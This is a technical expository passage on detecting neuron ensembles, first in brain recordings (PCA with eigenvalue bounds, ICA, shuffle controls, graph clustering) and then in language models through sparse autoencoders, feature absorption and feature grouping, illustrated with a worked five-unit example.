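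Z-scoring stops neurons with high firing rates from dominating the result, but it can make a single coincidence between neurons that rarely fire look like a perfect ensemble. If two neurons each fire only once in 1,000 bins, and both fire in the same bin, their correlation is exactly 1 and each has a z-score of about 32 in that bin. Li and colleagues avoided such cases by excluding neurons that fired less than 0.3 times per second on average.

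### Counting the ensembles

The components in PCA are the eigenvectors of the correlation matrix. Each component assigns a weight to every neuron, and its eigenvalue is the variance of the weighted sum of their z-scored activity. Each neuron's z-scored activity has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues of N neurons add up to N. If the neurons were independent and the recording infinitely long, every eigenvalue would be 1. When neurons fire together, some eigenvalues rise above 1 and others fall below it. An ensemble of k neurons with a correlation of r between every pair, and no correlation with other neurons, has one eigenvalue of 1 + (k − 1)r and k − 1 eigenvalues of 1 − r.

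In a real recording, even independent neurons have small correlations by chance, and these spread the eigenvalues around 1. According to the Marchenko–Pastur law, a result about large random matrices, the eigenvalues for N independent neurons and B bins should lie between (1 − √(N/B))² and (1 + √(N/B))². The researcher counts one ensemble for each eigenvalue above the upper bound.

If we record only whether each unit fires, the five-unit example has eigenvalues of about 2.92, 2.00, 0.08, 0 and 0. With 1,000 bins, the upper bound is (1 + √0.005)², or 1.15. Two eigenvalues exceed it, matching the number of ensembles. In 2011, Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues also used the lower bound, which is 0.86 here. They found that the number of eigenvalues outside the two bounds matches the number of neurons that belong to at least one ensemble, provided the ensembles are active strongly or often enough.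 In the example, all five eigenvalues lie outside the bounds, and all five units belong to an ensemble.

The law is exact only in the limit of very large recordings. Peyrache and colleagues note that for N independent neurons, the largest eigenvalue fluctuates around the upper bound by about N^(−2/3), which is 0.1 for 30 neurons. For the five units in the example it is 0.34, and adding this to the bound gives 1.49, which leaves the count unchanged.

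A weak ensemble's eigenvalue can fall below the upper bound. Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues simulated 40 neurons that fired about once per bin over 8,000 bins, with ensembles of four neurons that were active in 0.5% of the bins. The count of ensembles was right only if the members fired at least five spikes per bin when their ensemble was active. The upper bound is again 1.15, and by the eigenvalue formula, four neurons need a correlation of about 0.05 to exceed it. Five spikes per bin produce a correlation of about 0.07, but four produce only about 0.04.

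Short recordings make the problem worse because the bound rises as the number of bins falls. With fewer than 30 bins, the bound in the five-unit example is above 2.00, and we would probably count only one ensemble. Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues found the bound reliable only when there were more bins than neurons.

Slow signals cause the opposite error. The law assumes that each bin provides new information, which isn't true if a neuron's activity drifts slowly or a calcium signal takes a second to fade. For example, 100 neurons and 10,000 bins give an upper bound of 1.21. If the signals change only once every ten bins, the recording contains only 1,000 different columns, for which the bound is 1.73. Independent neurons will then produce eigenvalues between 1.21 and 1.73, which we would mistake for ensembles. *Detecting neural assemblies in calcium imaging data* (Mölter, Avitan and Goodhill,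 2018) gives this as the reason a method that relied on the bound found too many assemblies in simulated calcium recordings.

Changes in the overall firing rate can also produce a false ensemble. When an animal becomes more alert, many neurons may fire more at once, which makes every pair slightly correlated. Among 100 neurons, a correlation of 0.02 between all pairs gives an eigenvalue of 2.98. Z-scoring doesn't prevent this, because it puts the neurons on the same scale but doesn't remove the changes they share over time. Li and colleagues removed one source of such changes by excluding sharp-wave ripples (brief bursts of activity in the hippocampus) and the 100 milliseconds after each one.

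### Separating overlapping ensembles

The number of large eigenvalues can match the number of ensembles even when the components do not match the ensembles themselves. PCA first finds the component with the most variance, then the component at a right angle to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. The table shows the two components we keep in the five-unit example, before and after rotating them by 45 degrees.

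| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First component | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Second component | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Rotated component A | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.40 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Rotated component B | −0.06 | −0.06 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The first component mixes both ensembles, and the second contrasts them. After the rotation, each component has large weights for one pair of units and a moderate weight for unit 3, so unit 3 can belong to both ensembles.

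ICA finds this rotation by making the components' activity as statistically independent as possible. It looks for weighted sums whose distributions are as far from a bell curve as possible, because a mixture of several independent signals is usually closer to a bell curve than the signals themselves. This works well for ensembles that are usually silent and occasionally very active, but less well for ensembles that tend to be active together, since their activity isn't independent. "Coordinated neuronal ensembles" demonstrates the benefit with eight simulated neurons and two ensembles that share two of them. The principal components mixed the ensembles, but ICA separated them. In a real recording of 38 neurons, the combined method found nine ensembles of two to six neurons each.

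ICA doesn't determine the sign or scale of the weights, so Pompili and colleagues scale each list to length 1 and choose the sign that makes the largest weight positive. Some weights may still be negative, and Peter and colleagues object that these are hard to interpret. In the five-unit example, they arise because the rotation keeps the two components at right angles, which means that the products of their weights, taken unit by unit, must add up to 0. Both components give unit 3 a positive weight, so small negative weights elsewhere have to cancel its contribution. The negative weights on units 4 and 5 in ensemble 1 therefore don't mean that the ensemble suppresses those units.

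### Choosing the members

Li and colleagues report that most of their ensembles had a few neurons with high weights and many with weights close to zero. A common rule, used for instance in *Emerging many-to-one weighted mapping in hippocampus-amygdala network underlies memory formation*, is to count a neuron as a member if its weight is more than two standard deviations above the average. The rule works only for ensembles that are small compared with the recording. If all members have the same weight and all other neurons have zero weight, the members pass only if they make up less than a fifth of the neurons. No unit can pass in the five-unit example.

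Pompili and colleagues use Otsu's method, which divides the absolute weights into a high and a low group so that the group averages differ as much as possible, allowing for group size. For the rotated components in the table, it gives exactly the two ensembles, {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5}. But this result depends on how the weights are scaled. ICA software usually rescales the principal components to equal variance before rotating them. If we include the rescaling in the weights, those of component A become 0.65, 0.65, 0.36, −0.12 and −0.12, and Otsu's method leaves unit 3 out of both ensembles. Thresholding can therefore easily lose shared neurons even when the rotation has separated the ensembles correctly. "Coordinated neuronal ensembles" instead sets its threshold by repeating the analysis on 100 shuffled copies of the data to see how large the weights become by chance.

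### Following an ensemble over time

The activation strength measures how closely the activity in one bin matches an ensemble's weights. If wᵢ is the weight of neuron i and zᵢ(t) is its z-scored activity in bin t, the strength is

R(t) = Σ_(i≠j) wᵢ wⱼ zᵢ(t) zⱼ(t).

This is a quadratic form, a sum of products of pairs of activities. It leaves out the "diagonal" terms, in which a neuron's activity is multiplied by itself, because they could let a single very active neuron make the whole ensemble appear active. Suppose unit 1 fires a burst ten standard deviations above its average while the other four units are silent. The strength of ensemble 1 is −7, but would be about 35 if the diagonal terms were included.

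In the five-unit data, the strength of ensemble 1 is 6.5 when only ensemble 1 is active, −0.4 when only ensemble 2 is active, and 0.5 when neither is. The last value is positive because the deviations of two neurons below their averages also have a positive product. When both ensembles are active, the strength is 4.6. Li and colleagues count an activation when the strength peaks above 5, a threshold that would miss the bins in which both ensembles are active. A fixed threshold is convenient, but how strict it is depends on the number of neurons and their weights.

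Measuring strengths in the recording that supplied the weights also partly guarantees that they will be high. Peyrache and colleagues showed that a principal component's average strength in that recording equals its eigenvalue minus 1, so every component above the bound has a positive average. For this reason, Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues advise against comparing strengths in that recording with strengths in others.

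Peyrache and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring the patterns in different recordings from those used to find them. They recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex of four rats that were learning changing rules in a Y-shaped maze. They obtained 323 patterns from 63 sessions, then measured the strength of each in the sleep before and after the task. The patterns were stronger on average afterwards, which they interpret as a replay of the experience. For the patterns with the largest eigenvalues, 1% of the bins accounted for half of the difference. The replay came in short bursts, which a single measure for the whole sleep period would have hidden.

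### Shuffling controls

A researcher can also shuffle the data and repeat the analysis to estimate what would appear by chance. The choice of shuffle matters because each type preserves some features of the recording and destroys others.

| Shuffle | Preserves | Destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Put each neuron's bins in random order | How often each neuron has each spike count | All timing, including slow drift |
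| Move each neuron's whole record by a random amount, wrapping the end around to the start | Each neuron's own drift and rhythm | All relations between neurons |
| Move each spike by a small random amount | Slow changes, including those that neurons share | Precise synchrony |
| Exchange the neurons' activity at random within each bin | The overall activity in each bin | Which neurons are active together |

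Peyrache and colleagues shuffled each neuron's bins separately to check whether the uneven distribution of spike counts could have produced their large eigenvalues. After the shuffle, all eigenvalues fell within the Marchenko–Pastur range, so the uneven counts were not responsible. This test cannot rule out an effect of slow drift, because the shuffle also destroys the drift.

Shifting each neuron's whole record in time works better for slow signals. One method that Mölter and colleagues examined repeats this 500 times and keeps only eigenvalues above the 95th percentile of those from the shifted data. This threshold replaces the Marchenko–Pastur bound and allows for the slow decay of calcium signals. However, if two neurons drift up and down together, the shifts put their drifts out of step, so the shared drift in the original data can still pass as an ensemble.

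Moving individual spikes controls for shared drift, as in the simulations by Feldt and colleagues. *Multi-level encoding of reward, effort and choice across the frontal cortex* reports that moving spikes by up to 250 milliseconds lowered the peak in the correlation between pairs of neurons by 71%. Most of the synchrony therefore depended on fairly precise timing. Li and colleagues tested pairs of neurons more strictly, using 1,000 copies of the data in which spikes moved by at most 25 milliseconds.

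Peyrache and colleagues shuffled the neurons within each bin to test whether the replay they had found was just a general rise in activity. For one pattern, they compared its strength in each bin with the 99th percentile of 1,000 shuffles. In the sleep before the task, 1% of bins exceeded that threshold, as expected by chance, but in the sleep afterwards 3.4% did. Overall activity was similar in both periods, so this is good evidence that the particular combination of neurons mattered.

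### Other ways to find assemblies

Promax is an alternative to ICA for the rotation. Romano, Pérez-Schuster and colleagues (2017), in *An integrated calcium imaging processing toolbox*, use it because it concentrates each component on a few neurons without requiring the components to be at right angles. In the five-unit example, weight lists with equal weights on each ensemble's three members would not be at right angles, since both ensembles contain unit 3. Romano and colleagues then merge two assemblies if the dot product of their weight lists, each scaled to length 1, exceeds 0.6. For two assemblies of the same size with equal weights, this product is the share of members they have in common. The five-unit ensembles would stay separate because their product is only 1/3, but two such assemblies that are really distinct would be merged if they shared 70% of their members.

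Some methods start from whole patterns of activity instead of pairs of neurons. Frequent item set mining, which retailers use to find products that customers often buy together, searches for sets of neurons that are all active in the same bin unusually often. If we require a set to be active in at least 10% of bins and drop any set that we could enlarge without making it rarer, the five-unit example leaves {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5}, each active in 20% of bins, and unit 3 alone, active in 36%. Unlike the units in this example, real neurons sometimes fail to fire when their ensemble activates. If each of ten members independently fails to fire in 20% of activations, all ten are active together in only 11% of them.

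Similarity graph clustering is more tolerant of missing spikes. It also divides a graph, but the nodes are time bins instead of neurons. The researcher selects bins with high overall activity, links those with similar patterns, and divides the resulting graph by spectral clustering. The average pattern in each cluster of bins shows which neurons belong to the ensemble. Each bin is in only one cluster, but a neuron can be active in several clusters, so the ensembles can overlap. However, bins in which two ensembles are active could form their own cluster and look like a third ensemble. Mölter and colleagues found this method and ICA among the most accurate on simulated calcium data, but graph clustering took 10 to 1,000 times as long as other methods.

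None of these methods is designed to find neurons that fire one after another in a fixed order. Peter and colleagues search for such sequences with convolutional sparse coding. Each pattern aᵢ, which they call a motif, is a small table with a row for each neuron and a column for each of τ successive bins. A second signal, sᵢ, marks when the motif starts. The method looks for motifs and start times that reproduce the recording Y by minimising

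‖Y − Σᵢ sᵢ ⊛ aᵢ‖² + α Σᵢ ‖sᵢ‖₀ + β Σᵢ ‖aᵢ‖₁.

The symbol ⊛ means placing a copy of the motif at each start time and adding the copies up. The first term is the error. The second counts the activations and the third adds up the sizes of the motifs' entries, so minimizing them leads to few activations and motifs with few spikes. The algorithm alternates between finding the best start times for the current motifs and the best motifs for the current start times. The algorithm doesn't allow negative entries, which avoids the difficulty with ICA's weights.

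PCA and ICA found none of the three motifs in Peter and colleagues' simulation. Their own method can reach different solutions from different random starts. To decide which links between neurons to trust, they ran it ten times on another simulated data set and ten times on a shuffled copy. *Connecting the dots in the zona incerta* describes another detector, CAD, which can find assemblies at any time resolution and with any firing order.

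Most of these methods give a single answer with no measure of uncertainty. *Decoding neuronal ensembles from spatially-referenced calcium traces* (D'Angelo, Canale and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a Bayesian model that estimates the spikes and the ensembles together. The model assumes that neurons in the same ensemble share a curve of firing probability over time, and that neighbouring neurons are more likely to share one. The method then draws thousands of possible divisions of the neurons into ensembles, with more plausible divisions appearing more often. The share of draws that place two neurons in the same ensemble estimates the probability that they belong together. The variation in the number of ensembles across draws shows how uncertain that number is.

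D'Angelo and colleagues applied the model to 325 neurons in the hippocampus of a mouse exploring a circular arena. In one window of about seven seconds, it found nine clusters and nine neurons that belonged to none. Across all windows, half of all neuron pairs shared a cluster at least 30% of the time, which they present as a sign of stability. Some of these pairs may have shared a cluster because both neurons were silent, since the largest of the nine clusters consisted of 167 neurons with no relevant activity.

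The probabilities also don't account for overlap, since each draw is still a partition, with every unit in exactly one ensemble. If unit 3 appeared with units 1 and 2 in half of the draws and with units 4 and 5 in the other half, we couldn't tell whether it belonged to both ensembles or to only one, with the data leaving unclear which. The model might also put unit 3 in its own cluster, because its firing matches neither pair exactly.

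### Applying the standard method to artificial networks

The calculations work for any activation matrix. A brain recording covers so few neurons that a detected assembly may be a fragment of a larger one. In a language model, every unit can be recorded, so a detected assembly need not be missing any members.

The unlimited supply of text, however, makes the Marchenko–Pastur bound less useful. For the 3,072 neurons in one layer of GPT-2, the bound is 1.11 with a million independent tokens and 1.01 with 100 million. With 100 million tokens, three neurons with correlations of only 0.01 would count as an ensemble. Such a group may be real, but we would learn little about the network from it, so researchers would need a threshold based on effect size instead of statistical significance.

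Tokens in the same passage also aren't independent. They share a topic, so neurons that respond to the topic stay active for many tokens, much like a slow calcium signal. The bound will be too low for such data. A control similar to moving whole records would pair one neuron's activity on a text with another neuron's activity on a different text of the same length. Tokens have no duration in milliseconds, but shifting one neuron's activity by a few tokens would test whether two neurons respond to the same token or only to the same passage.

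Defining "active" is another difficulty. Spike counts are never negative, and a neuron that rarely fires is close to its average when silent. Neurons in GPT-2 can have slightly negative outputs, and those in LLaMA-2 can have large values of either sign. PCA and ICA accept negative values, but the activation strength stays the same if the sign of every z-score is reversed, so a group whose members are all far below their averages scores as high as one whose members are all as far above. The plain weighted sum of the z-scores distinguishes the two, but it also lets single neurons influence the score again. ICA also depends on the activity not being normally distributed, so it may fail to separate groups whose members are moderately active on most tokens.

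The most serious limit of the method is that it always finds fewer ensembles than there are neurons, because the eigenvalues add up to N and only those above 1 can indicate an ensemble. This hardly matters for a brain recording with nine ensembles among 38 neurons. But if the superposition hypothesis is right, a layer of a language model represents more properties than it has neurons. In the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained to store five properties in two dimensions, the method could find at most one. Dictionary learning removes this limit by allowing more patterns than units, provided only a few are active at once.

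## Dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders

Dictionary learning describes each activation vector, meaning one column of the activation matrix, as a sum of a few patterns from a long list. The list is the dictionary and the patterns are its atoms. Let x be the activation vector, D a matrix with one atom in each column, and z the code, which states how strongly each atom is active. The aim is then

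x ≈ Dz, with few nonzero entries in z.

The sequence method of Peter and colleagues is a variant of dictionary learning in which each atom covers several time bins. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, dictionary learning comes partly from neuroscience. In the 1990s, researchers decomposed natural images into sparse patterns and found that the patterns resembled the activity of cells in the primary visual cortex.

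Finding the best code is NP-hard even when the dictionary is known, as Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) explain in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. Classical algorithms therefore approximate the solution by alternating between improving the codes and improving the dictionary, which is too slow for the millions or billions of tokens that researchers use with language models. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is faster because it trains a small network to predict the code instead of solving a new problem for every vector.

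### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which computes the code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation vector from it:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the two b's are learned constants. The columns of W_dec are the atoms. A feature is one atom together with its activation on each input. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, includes SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features for a model with 2 billion parameters.

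Training minimises the average of this loss over many activation vectors:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of all feature activations, weighted by λ. Without the ReLU and the penalty, the encoder and decoder would both be linear, and *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) notes that PCA already gives the lowest error in that case.

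In the five-unit example, an encoder can compute the first activation as the average of units 1 and 2, and the second as the average of units 4 and 5. If the atoms are (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1, 1), the decoder reproduces all four kinds of column exactly. The encoder doesn't use unit 3 because its activity doesn't show which ensemble is on. But both of the decoder's atoms include it, so we should look for an ensemble's members in the decoder.

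### Keeping the code sparse

Penalising the number of active features, called L0, would be more direct. But this number doesn't change when an activation changes slightly, so gradient descent can't minimise it. Gradient descent can minimise the L1 penalty, but this penalty creates two problems. The first is that the SAE could lower the penalty without making the code any sparser, by making every activation tiny and every atom very long. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing each atom's length at 1.

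The other problem is shrinkage, where activations come out smaller than they should. If a single atom explains an input and its correct activation is a, the loss is lowest when the activation is a − λ/2. In the five-unit example, the first atom, scaled to length 1, is (0.58, 0.58, 0.58, 0, 0), and its correct activation is √3, or 1.73. With λ = 0.5, the loss is lowest at 1.48, so the SAE reconstructs each member's activity as 0.86 instead of 1. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports shrinkage of about 25% in an SAE with about 22 active features per input.

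Several other rules avoid shrinkage by deciding directly which features may be active.

| Rule | Which features stay active | What the researcher sets |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | Those worth their cost in the loss | λ |
| TopK | The k with the highest activations on each input | k |
| BatchTopK | The highest activations across a batch, k per input on average | k |
| JumpReLU | Those above a threshold learned for each feature | λ and details of how the threshold is trained |

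TopK is the easiest to tune, and researchers commonly report k between 32 and 150, but it allows the same number of features for every input. The columns in the five-unit example need zero, one or two atoms, so k = 1 fails when both ensembles are on. BatchTopK and JumpReLU let the number vary. JumpReLU needs an approximate gradient because its threshold, like L0, has no useful gradient. In the comparisons that "Understanding AI from the Inside" reviews, JumpReLU gave the best reconstruction for a given sparsity, but such gains did not reliably make SAEs more useful in later tasks.

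### When an atom is an ensemble

An atom's entries are weights on neurons only if the SAE was trained on neuron activations. In that case, the large entries identify the members of an ensemble, as in the five-unit example. Many SAEs are trained on the residual stream instead. Their atoms are directions in that space, where individual coordinates have no special status, so large entries don't identify members of an ensemble.

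A residual-stream atom still has some connection to neurons, since each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. A weighted group of neurons therefore always produces the same direction. But we cannot recover the group from the direction. In GPT-2, each layer's 3,072 neurons write to only 768 coordinates, so many different groups produce the same direction. Neurons in several earlier layers may also have contributed to it.

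Even an SAE trained on neuron activations may not produce small ensembles, because the sparsity rules limit how many atoms are active on an input, not how many neurons belong to an atom. An atom can have small weights on thousands of neurons, so the researcher has to choose a cut-off for membership, as with ICA.

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) build this limit into their method in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*. They decompose MLP activations by semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, in which an atom's weights can have either sign but its activations can't be negative, and they keep only the largest weights in each atom. In Llama, Gemma and GPT-2 models, they usually learned 100 to 400 atoms per layer. To test the atoms, they had a language model describe each one from the texts that activated it most, then write new sentences that did or did not fit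 the description. More than three quarters of the atoms matched the fitting sentences better than the others. The results were similar to those of much larger public SAEs and better than those of SAEs trained on the same data with the same number of atoms. The method has no learned encoder, and Shafran and colleagues had not tried it with 500 or more atoms, so it isn't yet a substitute for a dictionary larger than the layer.

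The atoms also overlap. The seven atoms for the days of the week share a core of neurons, and each day also has some neurons of its own. Amplifying the core in GPT-2 Large raised the model's scores for all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to one day raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered most of the others.

### Recovering the overlapping ensembles

In the five-unit example, reconstruction alone does not determine the atoms. The pair (1, 1, 0, −1, −1) and (0, 0, 1, 1, 1) also reproduces every column without negative activations, because the two sum to (1, 1, 1, 0, 0). But with this pair, both atoms must be active whenever ensemble 1 is active alone, which raises the average number of active atoms per column from 0.40 to 0.56 and also increases the L1 penalty. The sparsest two-atom dictionary with perfect reconstruction consists of the two ensembles.

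This depends on the size of the dictionary. A third atom, (1, 1, 2, 1, 1), could represent the columns in which both ensembles are on. The average number of active atoms would fall to 0.36, and the L1 penalty, for atoms of length 1, would fall from 0.69 to 0.67. The third atom would then look like an ensemble of all five units, which doesn't exist. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves a general version of this for the L1 loss. If the dictionary is wide enough, one of the best solutions has a separate atom for every data point, because an input that uses two atoms always has a lower L1 penalty with a single atom pointing in exactly the right direction. Real dictionaries are far too small for that, but a frequent combination of ensembles may well get its own atom.

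The example also relies on activations adding up. If unit 3 could not exceed 1, the column with both ensembles on would be (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), but the two correct atoms would still sum to 2 for unit 3, so a third atom would also improve the reconstruction.

### Nested ensembles and feature absorption

A dictionary with two atoms may no longer recover the ensembles if one ensemble depends on the other. Suppose ensemble 1 is on in 20% of columns, and ensemble 2 is on in a quarter of those and in no others. The only nonzero columns are then (1, 1, 1, 0, 0), in 15% of cases, and (1, 1, 2, 1, 1), in 5%. The table compares the correct dictionary with one whose atoms are these two columns.

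| | (1,1,1,0,0) and (0,0,1,1,1) | (1,1,1,0,0) and (1,1,2,1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Atoms needed when both ensembles are on | 2 | 1 |
| Average number of active atoms | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Average L1 penalty before multiplying by λ | 0.43 | 0.40 |

The incorrect dictionary is sparser by both measures. Its encoder can compute the first activation by subtracting unit 4 from unit 1, so the atom for ensemble 1 is inactive whenever ensemble 2 is active. This atom misses a quarter of the times ensemble 1 is active, though it looks right because it has the correct members and never fires when ensemble 1 is inactive. No atom represents ensemble 2 on its own.

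Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this problem feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. They first trained an SAE on artificial data with four features at right angles. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature could appear only together with another, the SAE merged the two directions into one atom and silenced the atom for the broader feature. Partial absorption also appeared when the narrower feature occurred without the broader one 5% of the time.

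They also proved that absorption lowers the L1 penalty. Let f₁ be the broad feature and f₂ the narrow one, and suppose the second atom is f₂ + δf₁. If the encoder adjusts to match, reconstruction is perfect for every δ from 0 to 1, but the activations needed when both features are present add up to 2 − δ. The penalty is therefore lowest at δ = 1, which is full absorption. The proof allows the second atom to grow longer than 1. If atoms are kept at length 1, the sum falls only from 2 to √2, but full absorption still gives the lowest penalty.

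The same thing happens in language models. One Gemma Scope SAE has a feature that seems to detect words starting with S, but on "short" a feature for that specific word fires instead. Chanin and colleagues found that the "short" feature's atom contains some of the "starts with S" direction, and that the model relied on this part to name the word's first letter. Removing the feature's activity made the model much less able to choose S over other letters, but it had little effect when they first took the "starts with S" direction out of the atom.

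They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including those that use TopK, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. Their test counts a case only if the main feature is inactive and a single other feature clearly takes its place, so it probably misses many. It also covers only first letters, so it's hard to say how common absorption is for other concepts.

Dorrell derives a more general rule that the best dictionary under the L1 loss never contains a nested feature, meaning one that turns on only while another is active. In an SAE for GPT-2, he found no such pair among 3,700 features. Such pairs did appear when he applied the same SAE to French or German text or to computer code, which it had not been trained on. So the absence of nested features is not evidence that the network lacks nested concepts. The rule also explains feature splitting, in which a feature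 for mathematics in a small SAE becomes separate features for algebra and geometry in a larger one.

Shafran and colleagues argue instead that splitting reflects how the model builds specific concepts from shared neurons, and need not be a by-product of SAE training. Their weekday experiment is good evidence for such a hierarchy in the neurons, but it doesn't conflict with Dorrell's result, because if the network contains a hierarchy, the SAE loss favors splitting it.

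Other methods don't necessarily do better on the nested example. Nonnegative factorisation cannot distinguish between the two dictionaries, since neither contains a negative number. ICA comes close to the incorrect dictionary because that dictionary's atoms have nearly uncorrelated activity (−0.10), whereas the two real ensembles have a correlation of 0.46. Maximising modularity (Q) on the Pearson correlations gives {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, but Q is only 0.003, barely higher than for a single group.

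We can call the second dictionary incorrect only because we know how the example works. A network with two ensembles, one of three units and one of five, that were never active together could produce the same columns. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the similar point that, without further assumptions, no method based on reconstruction can separate features that always occur together. The conditions under which Nelson and colleagues prove that SAEs give consistent results also exclude nesting. They require that, for every atom, there can be two inputs that share it and no other, but here any two inputs that share ensemble 2 also share ensemble 1.

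*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" for a different outcome, in which several specific atoms disappear and only their common part remains. Its model has an L0 penalty of λ for each active atom. If k specific features are on, and each has a part of its own with squared length α², the loss is λk with separate atoms and λ + α²k with a single shared atom. The shared atom therefore has the lower loss when λ is above α²k/(k − 1). The original five-unit example fits this model exactly, with unit 3 as the common part and α² = 2. When both ensembles are on, an atom for unit 3 alone gives a lower loss than the two correct atoms if λ is above 4. But the formula compares only these two options, and the atom (1, 1, 2, 1, 1) would give a lower loss than either. In tests on artificial data, TopK SAEs switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings.

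Absorption makes a single feature an unreliable detector, but this matters less if the aim is to find groups nobody has thought of. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are more useful for discovering unknown concepts than for detecting known ones. They cite a comparison on 113 classification tasks, in which classifiers using SAE features did no better than classifiers using the model's activations directly. Searching for ensembles is a form of discovery, but absorption still affects it by changing the list of members as well as when a feature fires.

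### Visual concepts in fragments

SAEs for image models often split a concept across several features in a way that resembles absorption. The image models divide an image into small square patches and compute an activation vector for each. A feature for grass may then fire on most of a lawn but leave gaps where other features fire instead.

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of this to the SAE's loss. The loss is a sum over separate patches, so rearranging them doesn't change it. There is therefore no extra penalty when an SAE describes neighbouring patches of the same lawn with different atoms. This cause is separate from nesting because it would remain even if no concept depended on another.

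Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, divides each patch's code into a smooth part and a local part. The loss penalises differences between the smooth parts of neighbouring patches, while the local part can represent edges and small objects. They compared it with standard SAEs on artificial images with known concepts, using 300 settings for each of four sparsity rules. With TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, Spatial-SAE was more accurate in every setting at identifying which concepts were present. With ReLU and an L1 penalty, it was more accurate in 85% of settings. Its reconstructions were better in every setting with JumpReLU and worse in every setting with the other three rules.

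Mencattini and colleagues also tested it on DINOv2, an image model, using photographs with labelled regions. For each type of object or surface, they took the feature that detected it best and compared its accuracy with that of a classifier trained on the labels. With TopK, the features reached 65.4% of the classifier's score on average, up from 57.5% for a standard SAE. Most of the loss in reconstruction was in fine detail. The improvement is moderate, but it suggests that a lower reconstruction error doesn't always mean better groups.

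Most methods for finding ensembles ignore the order of the columns in the same way. Shuffling whole columns of an activation matrix doesn't change the correlations or the results of modularity, PCA and ICA. When applied to language models, these methods therefore don't use the fact that neighbouring tokens often share a topic.

### One matrix, several factorisations

All three families of methods produce an answer that we can write in the same form. Let X be the activation matrix. Then

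X ≈ DZ,

where D has one column per group, with the weights of its units, and Z has one row per group, with its activity over time or across inputs. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) treats PCA, k-means, nonnegative factorisation and SAEs as versions of this one problem. Modularity doesn't minimise reconstruction error, so for graph clustering the equation describes only the form of the answer, not how the algorithm finds it.

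The equation has many solutions, as Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*. Given any D and Z, we can mix the columns of D and undo the mixing in Z without changing their product. This is why the principal components of the five-unit data and the two true ensembles fit equally well once we subtract each unit's average. We have to use the constraints to choose between them.

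A partition allows only one nonzero weight in each row of D, so units can't be shared between groups. K-means applied to the columns of X restricts Z instead, allowing only one active group per column. Units can then belong to several groups, but k-means would assign the columns in which both ensembles are active to a separate group.

PCA requires the columns of D to be orthogonal, which rules out overlapping ensembles with only positive weights. *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (2018) notes that the positive and negative entries of PCA components cancel when the components combine. ICA requires the rows of Z to be independent, which rules out ensembles that tend to be active together.

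SAEs drop all of these restrictions and require a sparse Z without negative entries. This requirement rules out nested ensembles and signals that are active most of the time. Dorrell shows that if a single varying signal is active on more than half of the inputs, the best dictionary represents it with two opposite atoms, which we might mistake for two ensembles that are never active together.

| | Can groups overlap? | Number of groups | Cost | Main failure |
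|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph clustering | No | At most the number of units; set by the resolution or the researcher | A score for every pair of units, then a fast search | Assigns shared units to one group; may merge small groups |
| PCA | Yes | Fewer than the number of units; eigenvalues above the chance bound | The same scores, then an eigenvalue calculation that grows with the cube of the number of units | Mixes ensembles in one component |
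| ICA | Yes | The same as for PCA | PCA plus a search for the best rotation | Distorts ensembles that tend to be active together |
| SAE | Yes | Chosen by the researcher; can exceed the number of units | Training on many activation vectors, often repeated to tune the sparsity | Absorbs nested ensembles and gives combinations their own atoms |

For a recording of 38 neurons, PCA and ICA take seconds, and there is rarely enough data to train a large dictionary. SAEs are better suited to language models, where data is almost unlimited and the main obstacle is the number of units. But an SAE with 65,000 features still leaves researchers with a long list to sort into groups. If absorption or splitting has spread an ensemble over several features, those features may still be active in the same passages, so researchers can look for groups among features as they would among units.

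## Grouping dictionary features that fire together

When an SAE splits an ensemble between several features, as in the nested version of the five-unit example, we can't tell from any single feature when the ensemble is active, but we can from the features together. Researchers therefore often add a second step, where they treat the features as units and cluster a graph of how often the features fire together. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) grouped features in *Anatomy of Post-Training* because an SAE may divide one behaviour among several narrow features, and they wanted to study whole behaviours.

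### One concept, several features

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied concepts that take many values, such as days of the week, years and colours, in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The model's activations for such a concept lie along a curve or surface that spans only a few dimensions, so a few features could in principle describe all of them. The five types of SAE they trained used many more features, each covering only part of the concept. Among the features for years, some fired on years with the same last digit, while others carried information about the decade.

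Features that share a concept may never fire together. For example, a feature for Monday and one for Tuesday will rarely be active on the same token, so their correlation is close to zero or slightly negative, even though they belong to the same group.

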